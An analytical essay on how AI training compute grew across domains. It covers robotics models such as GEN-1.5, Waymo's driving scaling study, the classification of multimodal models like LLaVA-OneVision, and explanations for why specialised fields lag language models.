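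By August 2026, Generalist's GEN-1.5 had been training for over eight months, and its error was still falling. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model could copy a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short, simple tasks, and 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data.

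Generalist does not report total training compute, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming that each second of recording becomes about 1,000 tokens, for example four images of 256 patches each. The next table applies this assumption to a network with 7 billion parameters that sees every recording once. It includes DYNA-2, which Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained on first-person video of people, although DYNA-2 may not have 7 billion parameters.

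| Data | Hours | Compute for one pass (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 4e22 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 8e22 |
| DYNA-2 | 1 million | 1.5e23 |
| Hypothetical | 100 million | 1.5e25 |

Training on the same recordings more than once would raise these totals. In 2025 Generalist's equipment could feed a model 6.85 years of recordings per day of training. If GEN-1.5 had 7 billion parameters and trained at that speed for eight months, it would have processed about 14 million hours of recordings, counting repeats, and used around 2e24 FLOP. That would be 20 times OpenVLA's total compute and about 200 times the compute used for its robot training. Grok 4 used over 200 times as much as this estimate for GEN-1.5. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because neither the model's size nor the number of tokens per second is public. Still, it suggests that the compute used for robot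 training has grown quickly since 2024, from a very low base.

### Control speed

A robot has to react while objects move, so it can't pause before responding as a chatbot can. The OpenVLA model produces about six commands a second on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, but some two-armed robots need 50 a second.

Memory causes most of the delay, as it does when other language models generate text. For each of the seven tokens in a command, the chip has to read almost all of the model's 15 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so the ceiling is

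1,000 ÷ (7 × 15) ≈ 9.5 commands per second

*OpenVLA* shows that a robot can fail more often when its model runs slowly. The developers stored the model's parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory but can require extra computation. On one graphics card, the 8-bit version produced only 1.2 commands a second, while the robot in the training data received five, and the success rate fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. The 4-bit version produced 3 commands a second and succeeded 71.9% of the time. Both versions predicted movements about equally well on recorded data, so the lower success rate came from the delay.

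Newer designs avoid much of this. A model can predict a whole series of movements at once, which the robot carries out while it waits for the next series. In π0.7, a small action expert generates the movements. Gemini Robotics runs its large network in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot. Each response takes about a quarter of a second but contains enough movements for the robot to make 50 a second. Physical Intelligence also offers customers models that run in the cloud (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

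Large robot models are practical, at least where the network connection is good and a short delay does no harm. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* that a start-up released a model with 50 billion parameters in October 2026. RT-2-X, from 2023, was slightly larger.

### Waymo's scaling study

Epoch AI's list of notable models contains no driving model with a compute estimate. Companies that run automated cars compete on their data and methods and publish little about either. A driving system may also consist of several networks that recognise objects, predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. Engineers retrain these networks repeatedly, so it is unclear which training runs to count.

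The most detailed public study is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the American robotaxi company Waymo. It used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The model receives five seconds of history, consisting of road lines, traffic lights and the positions of road users, and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once as a sequence of motion tokens.

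They trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. For a budget of C, the best number of parameters N and of training examples D followed

N ∝ C^0.63, D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the compute, the model should be about four times as large and train on almost three times as many examples. The best driving models were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of driving data to cover the rare cases, and because driving requires less stored knowledge than language.

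These training runs were small. One pass through all 541 million examples with the largest model would take about 1.5e20 FLOP, less than was used to train DD-PPO. Earlier academic studies used even less compute, and Baniodeh and colleagues mention two that used less than 1e18 FLOP.

Prediction error fell with compute as a power law plus a constant, so the gains had begun to shrink. Baniodeh and colleagues think the constant probably comes from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified scene descriptions, though it may instead reflect how unpredictable traffic is. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that gains flattened similarly for a model that imitates recorded driving, but at a far smaller scale, after about 20,000 scenes.

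#### From prediction to driving

A model that predicts traffic well may still drive badly, because its own small errors can lead it into situations missing from the recordings. Waymo tested this by fine-tuning the models to plan a route for one car and letting them drive in 30-second simulations. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures decreased as training compute increased, roughly in line with prediction error. Training compute varied by only a little over two orders of magnitude, too narrow a range to establish a scaling law.

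Waymo also trained models on only the movements of surrounding traffic, leaving out those of its own cars. These models could still predict how a Waymo car would move, and ten miles of observed driving were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations. Every car on the road adds to the observations, so driving data are much easier to collect than recordings of hands at work. The result may not apply to video from other sources, because all the recordings came from Waymo's sensors.

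### Clusters, training runs and the car's computer

Driving companies more often disclose the size of their computing clusters than the compute behind a model. Tesla told shareholders in January 2025 that it had completed Cortex, a cluster of about 50,000 H100 chips in Texas. At 30% utilisation, the whole cluster could supply in 30 days

50,000 × 30 × 86,400 seconds × 9.9e14 × 0.3 = 3.8e25 FLOP

This equals Epoch AI's figure for Llama 3.1-405B, but it doesn't measure the compute used to train any one Tesla model, because a company divides such a cluster among many experiments, networks and other jobs, such as labelling video. In Meta's DINOv3 project, the main run used less than 1% of the chip time.

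Wayve, a British company, has given enough detail to estimate an actual run. It trained the main network of GAIA-1, a 2023 world model that generates driving video, for 15 days on 64 A100s:

64 × 15 × 86,400 seconds × 3.12e14 × 0.3 = 7.8e21 FLOP

According to Baniodeh and colleagues, GAIA-1 was trained on 4,700 hours of driving data, about a hundredth of Waymo's total. Its world model has 6.5 billion parameters, far more than Waymo's planning models, but it generates video for research and isn't used to steer a car.

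A network that steers has to run on the car's own computer, since a lost connection at speed could be fatal. In its simulations, Waymo's model compared 128 possible paths ten times a second. For the version with 118 million parameters, this takes about

scene: 2 × 5.1e7 parameters × 673 tokens = 7e10 FLOP

paths: 2 × 6.7e7 parameters × 22 tokens × 128 = 3.8e11 FLOP

for each decision, or 4.5e12 FLOP per second. Nvidia's Drive Orin, a widely used car computer, has an advertised peak of 2.5e14 operations per second, so the model would fit easily. A network 50 times larger would need almost all of that peak, and the car also has to process its camera images.

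Waymo found that sampling more paths made small models competitive with larger ones. Past a certain point, however, a larger model gave better results for the same computation.

A limit on the size of the network also limits training compute, unless the data grow to compensate. To spend as much as Grok 4 did on a network with a billion parameters, a developer would need

5.0e26 ÷ (6 × 1e9) = 8e16 tokens

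or about 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1-405B saw. Distillation offers a way out, as it does for vision encoders. Waymo has described training large driving models in its data centres and distilling them into smaller ones for its cars. The training run can then be much larger than the car's computer would suggest.

### Data, hardware cost and speed as limits

For robots that handle objects, a shortage of data has probably limited growth in training compute the most. *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) examined 198 research papers and found that robot models improve with compute, model size and data, so developers had reason to increase all three. Chips were also available. OpenVLA was trained on 64 A100s, a small cluster by 2024 standards. But somebody has to perform each robot demonstration, whereas text and images already existed in bulk.

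Generalist announced in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". It was then adding 10,000 hours of data a week, and its growth to half a million hours by April 2026 fits that rate. In *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, 董 reports that Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot thinks a robot able to do everyday tasks on request may need around 100 million hours. At 10,000 hours a week, that would take about 190 years to collect. Yao's number is a guess, and Generalist expects to collect data faster, but his estimate is hard to reconcile with Generalist's claim.

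Yao also estimates the gap between robot data and the data used to train leading language models at more than 10,000-fold. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per second, Generalist's half a million hours of recordings amount to 1.8 trillion tokens, which would make the gap with Llama 3.1-405B only about ninefold. This comparison understates the shortage because successive images of a hand are nearly identical. Generalist found that the quality and variety of its recordings mattered more than their volume.

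Hardware costs matter mainly because they make data expensive. A remotely operated robot that works 40 hours a week records about 2,000 hours a year, so collecting 100 million hours in a year would take 50,000 robots, each with an operator. Wearable devices and video can record people working without a robot, which is why the largest datasets of 2026 show people. Someone still has to do the work, but a company can record people who already do it for a living.

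Driving models are probably limited more by the car's computer than by data. Ordinary journeys supply data at little extra cost, and Waymo's best models were small enough to run on board. Examples of unusual traffic remain scarce, but a larger fleet encounters more of them.

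## Sorting models by domain when one model does many things

Drawing a trend for one domain requires deciding which models belong to it. AlexNet and AlphaGo each fit easily into one domain, but GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra work with both text and images, so Epoch AI labels them as both language and vision models. Grok 4 also has a speech label. Counting Grok 4 under all three labels adds its 5.0e26 FLOP to three trends. In the speech trend, the largest speech-only model used about 1/61,000 as much compute.

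### How published charts group the models

To avoid double counting when it compares language and vision, Epoch AI sorts models into three groups: those labeled language but not vision, those labeled vision but not language, and those labeled both. The third group has 46 entries, from OpenAI's CLIP in January 2021 to Grok 4.

This split makes compute in the language group appear to plateau, although the largest training run overall grew tenfold between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 4. Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024 and trained with 3.8e25 FLOP, was still the group's largest model in September 2025. GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 all used more compute, but they belong to the third group because they accept images.

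The labels are inconsistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro answers questions about images but has no vision label, so it counts as a language model. CLIP and SigLIP both learned to match images with captions, but CLIP is in the third group and SigLIP is in the vision group. Gato, which played Atari games from the screen, is in the language group. Minerva, built for mathematics and science, has only a language label.

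Many readers see these data in Our World in Data's chart *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain*, which is based on Epoch AI's figures "with major processing". The chart's notes give the unit and the data source, but not the rule for placing models with several labels. In any chart that puts each model in a single category, giving these models a category of their own removes the largest runs from the language trend, while placing each under its main domain removes them from the vision trend.

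### LLaVA-OneVision-72B

The largest model in the vision group is LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which ByteDance and several universities released in August 2024. Its training compute was 3.0e24 FLOP, 16 times that of ViT-22B, the previous largest model in the group. If it is counted as a vision model, the plateau in vision ends, and the training compute of the largest model has grown 6.4-fold a year since ViT-22B.

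The label is debatable even by Epoch AI's own practice. Two earlier LLaVA models from 2023 have both a vision and a language label, as does Nvidia's NVLM-D 72B, which has the same listed compute and also answers questions about images.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-OneVision*, joined the vision encoder SigLIP to the language model Qwen2-72B through a small network called a projector. Training raises

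p(answer | image, question) = Π p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the answer's i-th token. The first stage trains only the projector, and the later ones adjust the whole model.

| Stage | Samples | Visual tokens per sample, at most | Visual tokens in total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the projector | 558,000 | 729 | 0.04e10 |
| Detailed captions and documents | 4 million | 3,645 | 1.5e10 |
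| Instructions about single images | 3.2 million | 7,290 | 2.3e10 |
| Single images, sets of images and video | 1.6 million | 7,290 | 1.2e10 |

The total is at most 5.0e10 visual tokens. The complete model has 73.2 billion parameters, so the usual operation count gives

6 × 7.32e10 parameters × 5.0e10 tokens = 2.2e22 FLOP

This is less than 1% of the listed total and about a ninth of the figure for ViT-22B. The questions and answers add few text tokens compared with the thousands that a detailed image can take up. The estimate is probably too high overall, because many images need fewer tokens than the maximum and about 14% of the samples in the third stage contain only text.

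The remaining 99% is almost all inherited from Qwen2-72B, whose 3.0e24 FLOP imply about 7 trillion training tokens. SigLIP accounts for another 4.9e21 FLOP. Adding that to the new training gives 2.7e22 FLOP of visual training, about what Noisy Student used in 2019, so by this count LLaVA-OneVision-72B doesn't end the plateau.

But the inherited text training seems to help with images. Li and colleagues built three versions with language models of different sizes and trained them the same way.

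| Test | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 31.4% | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| BLINK (unusual visual tasks) | 52.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |

The larger language models did much better on questions that require knowledge or reading, but about the same on BLINK. The comparison can't isolate the effect of text pretraining, because a larger network also uses more compute on every image during visual training. Still, the 3.0e24 FLOP of text training probably contributed something to the model's ability to answer college-level questions about diagrams.

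### Four sorting rules

Researchers could sort a model that does many things by its main purpose, by every label that applies, by the share of each type of data in its training, or by new compute only. The table shows how much of each model's compute counts as vision under each rule. It leaves out image and video generators. ViT-22B accounts for 1.9e23 FLOP in every row.

| Rule | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | GPT-4 | Largest vision total by July 2025 |
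|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 3.0e24 | None | 3.0e24 (LLaVA-OneVision-72B) |
| Every label | 3.0e24 | 2.1e25 | 5.0e26 (Grok 4) |
| Share of data | About 2.7e22 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| New compute only | About 2.2e22 | 2.1e25, not divided by type | 1.9e23 (ViT-22B), without general models |

Sorting models by main purpose puts each one in a single domain, but someone has to judge what that purpose is. Li and colleagues built LLaVA-OneVision to understand images and video, but it also holds conversations, so either "vision" or "language" would be a reasonable label. That choice determines whether vision compute grew 16-fold after ViT-22B or not at all. The rule also leaves out whatever GPT-4 learned from images.

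Counting a model under every label makes the vision trend a copy of the language trend. The compute record for vision models rises about 95-fold in March 2023, when GPT-4 passes Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind model for images and text. Growth averages 5.1-fold a year from AlexNet to Grok 4, compared with 3.5-fold from AlexNet to ViT-22B. This method gives a reasonable measure of the compute behind the most capable systems that can read an image, but it shows very little about how much of that compute was spent on images. Adding up the domains would also count Grok 4 three times.

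Dividing a run's compute by each domain's share of the training data comes closest to measuring how much compute developers used for learning from images, but the result depends on the unit used to measure the data. SigLIP turns a picture of 384 × 384 pixels into 729 tokens, while ViT-22B used 256 for each image. LLaVA-OneVision uses up to 7,290 for a single large picture, so the same photograph can count ten times as much in one stage of training as in another. The result also depends on which tokens are counted. Almost all the tokens in LLaVA-OneVision's visual training come from images, but the model learns to predict only text.

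Counting only new compute excludes compute inherited from earlier training, which is the main distortion in the LLaVA-OneVision example. It does much the same for OpenVLA, where robot training made up about a tenth of the total. Epoch AI already records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, which covers training that the developers call fine-tuning or that clearly starts from a pretrained model in a distinct phase. But counting only new compute can't divide a run between domains if it mixed text and images from the start.

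Some of the listed totals, such as the one for SPHINX, already exclude the compute used to train the base model. VILA1.5-13B, an image and text model from Nvidia and MIT, is listed at 2.3e21 FLOP, and the first LLaVA model at 7.8e22. Both contain a language model with 13 billion parameters, so the 34-fold difference comes mostly from whether the total includes that model's training.

None of the four rules settles whether image generation belongs to vision. Epoch AI's vision group includes Movie Gen Video at 1.6e24 FLOP, eight times the compute of ViT-22B, and this compute can't be attributed to a chatbot the model was built on. If video generation counts, the plateau ended in October 2024 regardless of how LLaVA-OneVision is classified. For a trend in image recognition, counting only new compute and leaving out general models seems the most useful of the four rules, provided the chart is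 labeled that way. The result is a real plateau in standalone models, but it can't establish whether developers stopped training on images.

### What developers disclose about their data

LLaVA-OneVision documents its visual training data in unusual detail, listing the datasets and the number of samples from each, even where a dataset supplied only a few hundred. It also reports that 99.8% of the data in the second stage is synthetic, including new captions that an earlier LLaVA model generated for 3.5 million images. Neither total includes the compute used to generate those captions.

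Developers of the largest models generally name the kinds of data they used without giving proportions. Meta describes its Llama 4 models, from April 2025, as natively multimodal, meaning that they trained on text and images together from the start instead of having an encoder attached later. It put the training data at more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, with no breakdown. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, by training its language model Kimi K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. With 32 billion active parameters, that comes to

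6 × 3.2e10 × 1.5e13 = 2.9e24 FLOP

or about as much as Kimi K2's original training. Alibaba likewise gives no breakdown of the sound, images and text behind its speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR.

Even without a breakdown, it is possible to work out how large the visual share would have to be to match ViT-22B.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Visual share needed to match ViT-22B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, further training only | 2.9e24 | 7% |
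| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | 5.2e25 | 0.4% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0e26 | 0.04% |

These shares double if ViT-22B used 3.9e23 FLOP, as the operation count suggests, but they are still small for the largest models. If 1% of Grok 4's training compute went into images, that would be 5e24 FLOP, 26 times the figure listed for ViT-22B. The compute used to learn from images has therefore probably kept growing since 2023, in models that most charts classify as language or put in a mixed group. This evidence is indirect, and xAI could in principle have used less than 1% of the compute on images.

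### General models in biology

Biology has the same sorting problem on a smaller scale. Meta's Galactica, which used 3.2e23 FLOP, is labeled as both language and biology but learned mostly from text. If every label counts, it was the largest biology model from November 2022 until xTrimoPGLM-100B in July 2023, with over four times the compute of ESM2-15B. Newer products could produce a much bigger jump. *No. 024* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for biochemistry, genomics and chemistry that became available in a life-sciences workbench in August 2026. If OpenAI built it on one of its large general models, its total compute would far exceed that of every protein model, even without counting the biological training.

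We can also judge whether general models belong in a domain by who uses them. Abrishami's October 2026 Epoch AI analysis, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model. That is nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

Actual use of language models is almost certainly higher. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimated use from changes in word frequencies in open-access biomedical papers. By the end of 2025, 89% of papers contained more of the vocabulary that language models favour than would otherwise be expected. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one covers preprints and the other published papers. Kobak also measured help with writing, which many scientists may not think worth acknowledging. Signs of model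 use appeared in 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections and 32% of those in methods sections.

Scientists mostly don't use language models in place of specialised ones. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. They found little overlap in tasks, with scientists using language models for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data. The scientists surveyed used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants.

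Most of the team behind that study work for Google or Google DeepMind, which develop both Gemini and AlphaFold and would like the two to complement each other. But the finding agrees with OpenAI's data, and it makes sense because a chatbot can summarise a paper about a protein without being able to calculate the protein's shape.

Displacement is more plausible in literature search, where chatbots and specialised tools do the same job. The Japanese article *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* reports a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers in all fields, who named the AI tools they used most. General chatbots made up 75.9% of the answers and specialised literature tools 5.6%. A survey from one month can't show whether the specialised tools lost users or never had many.

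Mathematicians have gone further in using general models for research itself. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. It makes more sense to count a general model's compute as mathematics compute than as biology compute, at least until such models can predict a protein's structure without using a specialised model.

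## Why training compute grew at different rates

Every specialised model with a published estimate used far less training compute than Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's list. The table lists the largest model in each of ten domains and how many times as much compute Grok 4 used. The last column repeats the comparison with a higher compute figure where one exists, either for a system outside the list or from a fuller count.

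| Domain | Largest model in the list | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used | With a higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video generation | Movie Gen Video | Oct 2024 | 1.6e24 | 310× | At most 50× (three generators that probably passed 1e25) |
| Biology | ESM3 | Jun 2024 | 1.1e24 | 450× | 220× (Evo 2) |
| Image generation | Parti | Jun 2022 | 5.1e23 | 980× | – |
| Image recognition | ViT-22B | Feb 2023 | 1.9e23 | 2,600× | 1,300× (operation count) |
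| Games | AlphaStar | Oct 2019 | 1.1e23 | 4,500× | 1,600× (AlphaGo Zero with self-play) |
| Robotics | RDT-1B | Oct 2024 | 4.1e22 | 12,000× | 250× (GEN-1.5, a very rough estimate) |
| Weather | Pangu-Weather | Jul 2023 | 4.0e22 | 12,500× | – |
| Speech | ContextNet + Noisy Student | Jan 2020 | 8.2e21 | 61,000× | 4,200× (Omnilingual ASR) |
| Mathematics | AlphaTensor | Oct 2022 | 7.1e20 | 700,000× | 6,000× (with the games it played) |
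| Recommendation | DLRM-2020 | May 2019 | 4.0e18 | 125 million× | 1,600× (a year of training at Meta in 2024) |

The models in the table were trained mostly from scratch. The table leaves out LLaVA-OneVision-72B, Minerva and OpenVLA, which inherited about 90% or more of their training compute from the models they were built on. With inherited compute included, Grok 4 used 170 times as much as LLaVA-OneVision-72B, 190 times as much as Minerva and 4,500 times as much as OpenVLA.

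Part of each gap exists because some systems are older than others. AlphaStar was the largest run in the list when it appeared in 2019, so the question is why no larger game system followed it. Six explanations are plausible, but each fits only some domains.

### Supply of data

Weather forecasting fits well with the explanation that limited data slows the growth of training compute. The ERA5 record grows by about 2% a year, and developers can't buy more years of past weather. Large networks trained on the record many times start to memorise it.

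A shortage of data can stop training compute from growing, but plentiful data isn't enough to make it grow. Developers can generate as many games through self-play as they are willing to compute, yet no later game system in the list used more training compute than AlphaStar. Meta's stock of training data for recommendation more than doubled in two years, but its recommendation models still used far less training compute than the largest language models.

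### How fast error falls with compute

Some tasks may simply repay extra compute better than others. Researchers describe the relationship with

loss = floor + (k ÷ C)^α

where C is training compute and k is a constant. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because the data are partly random. A larger exponent α means faster progress towards the floor.

Two studies compared several fields with similar methods. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Baidu on growing shares of each dataset, so their exponents describe the effect of more data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of more compute by training transformers on images, video and computer-generated mathematics problems, and using GPT-3's results for language.

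| Task | Exponent for data (2017) | Exponent for compute (2020) | Cut in loss above the floor from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.066 | 0.048 | 10% |
| Translation | 0.128 | – | – |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | – | – |
| Images | 0.309 (recognition) | 0.10 to 0.19 (generation) | 21% to 35% |
| Video | – | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics problems | – | 0.17 | 32% |

Language has the smallest exponent in both studies, so it would have come last if developers had put their compute where error falls fastest. Weather does not fit that explanation either, since its models remain small even though later experiments by Yu and colleagues imply exponents for data of about 0.36 to 0.5. Proteins fit it better, because a protein model's error falls slowly with compute and the growth of training compute in that field slowed after 2021.

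The opposite reading is that a small exponent creates a need for compute. Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1 ÷ α) times as much compute, or about 140 times for video and 1.9 million times for language. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used this logic to project what each field would need. They took target accuracies from experts and earlier studies, and calculated

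growth in data = (current error ÷ target error)^(1 ÷ β)

where β is the exponent for data. For a language model that predicts words, the target was to cut the loss from 3.37 to 2.48:

(3.37 ÷ 2.48)^(1 ÷ 0.066) ≈ 100

Image recognition needed a much larger improvement than language modeling, from 19.4% error on ImageNet to 5%, but its error fell faster as data increased, so about 80 times as much data would be enough. Networks have to grow with their data, and the projected language model was also far larger. One pass through its data would have taken 31,000 days on a single accelerator chip, compared with 93 days for speech and 84 for images.

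The projected order was correct. GPT-3 appeared a year later with seven times the 24 billion parameters projected for the word model, while speech and image models stayed smaller. But the projection assumed that error would keep falling at the same rate all the way to the target. Google trained ViT-22B on about 3,000 times as many images as ImageNet contains, and its error on ImageNet was still 9.4%. This isn't a clean test, since Google's images had noisier labels and ImageNet's own labels contain mistakes. Proteins also contradict this second reading. Error falls even more slowly for protein models than for language models, so protein models should need the most compute, yet nobody has trained one on the scale of GPT-4.

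#### What a tenfold larger run buys

Exponents from different tasks are hard to compare, as the fits by Henighan and colleagues show. With C in petaflop-days, each about 1e20 FLOP, they found

language loss = (C ÷ 3.47e8)^(−0.048)

video loss = 0.95 + (C ÷ 2.2e−5)^(−0.14)

The language formula includes no floor because even the largest models were still too far from one to allow an estimate. The next table shows the effect of raising C from 1 to 10.

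| | Loss at C = 1 | Loss at C = 10 | Cut in total loss | Cut in loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2.57 | 2.30 | 10% | 10% |
| Video | 1.17 | 1.11 | 5% | 28% |

The exponent for video is almost three times as large as the one for language. The larger run therefore appears almost three times as effective for video as for language when measured by the loss above the floor, but half as effective when measured by total loss.

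Neither percentage measures how much a user would pay for better predictions. A language token is a piece of a word, while a video token in these experiments describes a small part of a 64 × 64 pixel frame. The exponent also depends on how error is measured and, for image generation, on resolution. When Hestness and colleagues tested the same image networks on two measures, the exponent was 0.309 for the share of images where the first guess was wrong and 0.488 for the share where the right answer wasn't among the top five guesses. In the OpenAI experiments, the exponent for generating images fell from 0.19 at 8 × 8 pixels to 0.10 at 32 × 32.

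Further training can still be useful when the loss is close to its floor. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators to recognise objects, and recognition kept improving with network size even after the gains in generation had begun to level off. Much of what the networks learned about objects apparently came with the last small reductions in loss.

The news outlet Transformer reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but didn't seem markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements the other companies had. The returns to compute therefore depend on the developer as well as the domain.

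### A ceiling on the task

A program that already plays perfectly can't benefit from more training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, observed this directly in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and compared the best with a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Between random and perfect play, strength followed

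Elo relative to perfect play = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × board width − 4,400

with C in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points until the score reached zero, and after that more compute brought nothing. By this formula, perfect play takes 1.6e16 FLOP on a 9 × 9 board and seven times as much for each step up in width.

On a 19 × 19 board, the size used for Go, the same formula gives about 4e24 FLOP, or 40 times AlphaStar's total. This estimate is for a simpler game and far outside the tested range, but it suggests that training compute for Go programs stopped growing well before they reached the best possible play. Growth probably stopped because the programs had surpassed human players. Once AlphaGo Zero had beaten every earlier program, including the one that defeated Lee Sedol, researchers had little left to demonstrate with a stronger version.

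StarCraft II fits less well, because AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, but not all, when DeepMind stopped enlarging it. Robotics doesn't fit at all, because robot models have plenty of room to improve but their training runs are still small. GEN-1.5, for example, failed at two in five short, simple tasks after one demonstration. Growth can also continue after models pass a human benchmark. Once language models reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad, their developers moved on to unsolved problems.

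### Revenue and willingness to spend

Sevilla and colleagues noticed a group of unusually large models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the trend at the time. Large corporations trained these models, and Sevilla and colleagues presume that bigger budgets allowed them to use more compute, though they aren't confident that the models form a separate group. AlphaGo had no paying users, which suggests that a company may fund a very large run for research or prestige.

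Repeating such runs every year at several times the cost is harder without income, which language models provide. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that cheaper and more capable models attract more users, who bring the company revenue, feedback and a clearer view of future demand. OpenAI is defending its own spending, but the growth of the largest language runs is consistent with this account.

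Recommendation is the main counterexample. Meta's recommenders support its advertising business, and its 2024 design clearly raised engagement. Yet a year of training used only about as much compute as training GPT-3. A profitable model doesn't need a frontier-scale training run if a smaller run achieves most of the gain, or if a larger model would respond too slowly.

Commercial pressure can even reduce the compute used in a training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. Additional training after pretraining was giving good returns, but scaling it up further would have delayed the release in a competitive market.

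An overall shortage of chips explains little of the difference between domains. According to Lee, the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate it could supply ESM3's training compute in about two hours and Pangu-Weather's in four minutes. Most biologists and weather forecasters don't have access to a data centre that large, and the companies that own one have preferred to use it for general models.

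### Limits on running the model

A driving model has to fit on the car's computer and react several times a second, which limits the size of its network and has probably held back its training compute. Weather models face much looser limits, because a global forecast takes minutes on one chip and weather agencies already run supercomputers for their conventional forecasts. The agencies could run a network hundreds of times larger, but nobody has shown that the available data would make one worthwhile.

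Language models also don't fit the explanation that serving costs limit training compute. Their developers serve more than a billion people, which makes every extra parameter expensive, yet language models have the largest training runs.

One reason is that limiting a network's size doesn't limit the compute used to train it. A developer can train a small network on more data, or train a large one and distill it into a smaller one. Extra training also reduced the search that Jones's Hex programs needed during play, so a tight limit on the compute for running a model can be a reason to train it longer. Such a limit restricts training compute mainly where data are also scarce.

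### Transfer from one run to many tasks

Mathematics shows most clearly how one language training run can serve other fields. The mathematics networks that Henighan and colleagues trained from scratch had a large scaling exponent, 0.17, which might have encouraged someone to build a much larger one. But they were trained on artificial problems, and larger networks improved on harder problems only as much as their gains on the training problems predicted. The systems that later proved new theorems came from general models that had already been trained on textbooks, papers and code.

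Transfer works less well where the data have little in common with text or photographs. It hasn't produced a leading weather model, and a recommender that used only the content of items did much worse than one that used data on who had chosen them. Biologists mostly use language models alongside specialised models.

The transformer transferred easily from language to other domains. Henighan and colleagues used almost the same settings for images, video and mathematics, and in every domain the best network size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.7. Having a design that could scale therefore doesn't explain why language led, because by 2020 developers in other fields had one too, along with evidence that it improved predictably. But they had fewer uses over which to spread the cost.

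Revenue and transfer together fit more of the table than any single explanation. General models have both. Video, biology and recommendation have commercial uses but benefit only to a limited extent from text models, and their training runs are among the largest specialised ones. Weather has less of either. Image recognition, speech recognition and mathematics benefit greatly from transfer, so developers have less reason to train large separate models for them. This is a judgement, because ten domains are too few to separate six causes that often occur together.

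### Three kinds of stall

A flat line on a chart of training compute can mean that developers stopped scaling, that general models replaced specialized ones, or that developers stopped publishing. Later systems usually show which happened.

Training compute for Go programs stopped growing after AlphaGo Zero. Developers kept releasing new programs with enough detail to estimate their compute, and these used less than AlphaGo Zero. KataGo's developer set out to make training more efficient, and QZero used seven GPUs in 2026. A single smaller model isn't enough to show that growth has stopped in a domain. In weather forecasting, GenCast made better forecasts than GraphCast with less training compute, but its successor, FGN, used about 12 times as much compute as GenCast.

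General models now do much of the work in image recognition. ViT-22B still holds the training compute record for standalone image models, while the leading systems that answer questions about images either pair a modest image encoder with a large language model or learn from text and images together. Compute for learning from images has probably kept growing, but it is counted under general models.

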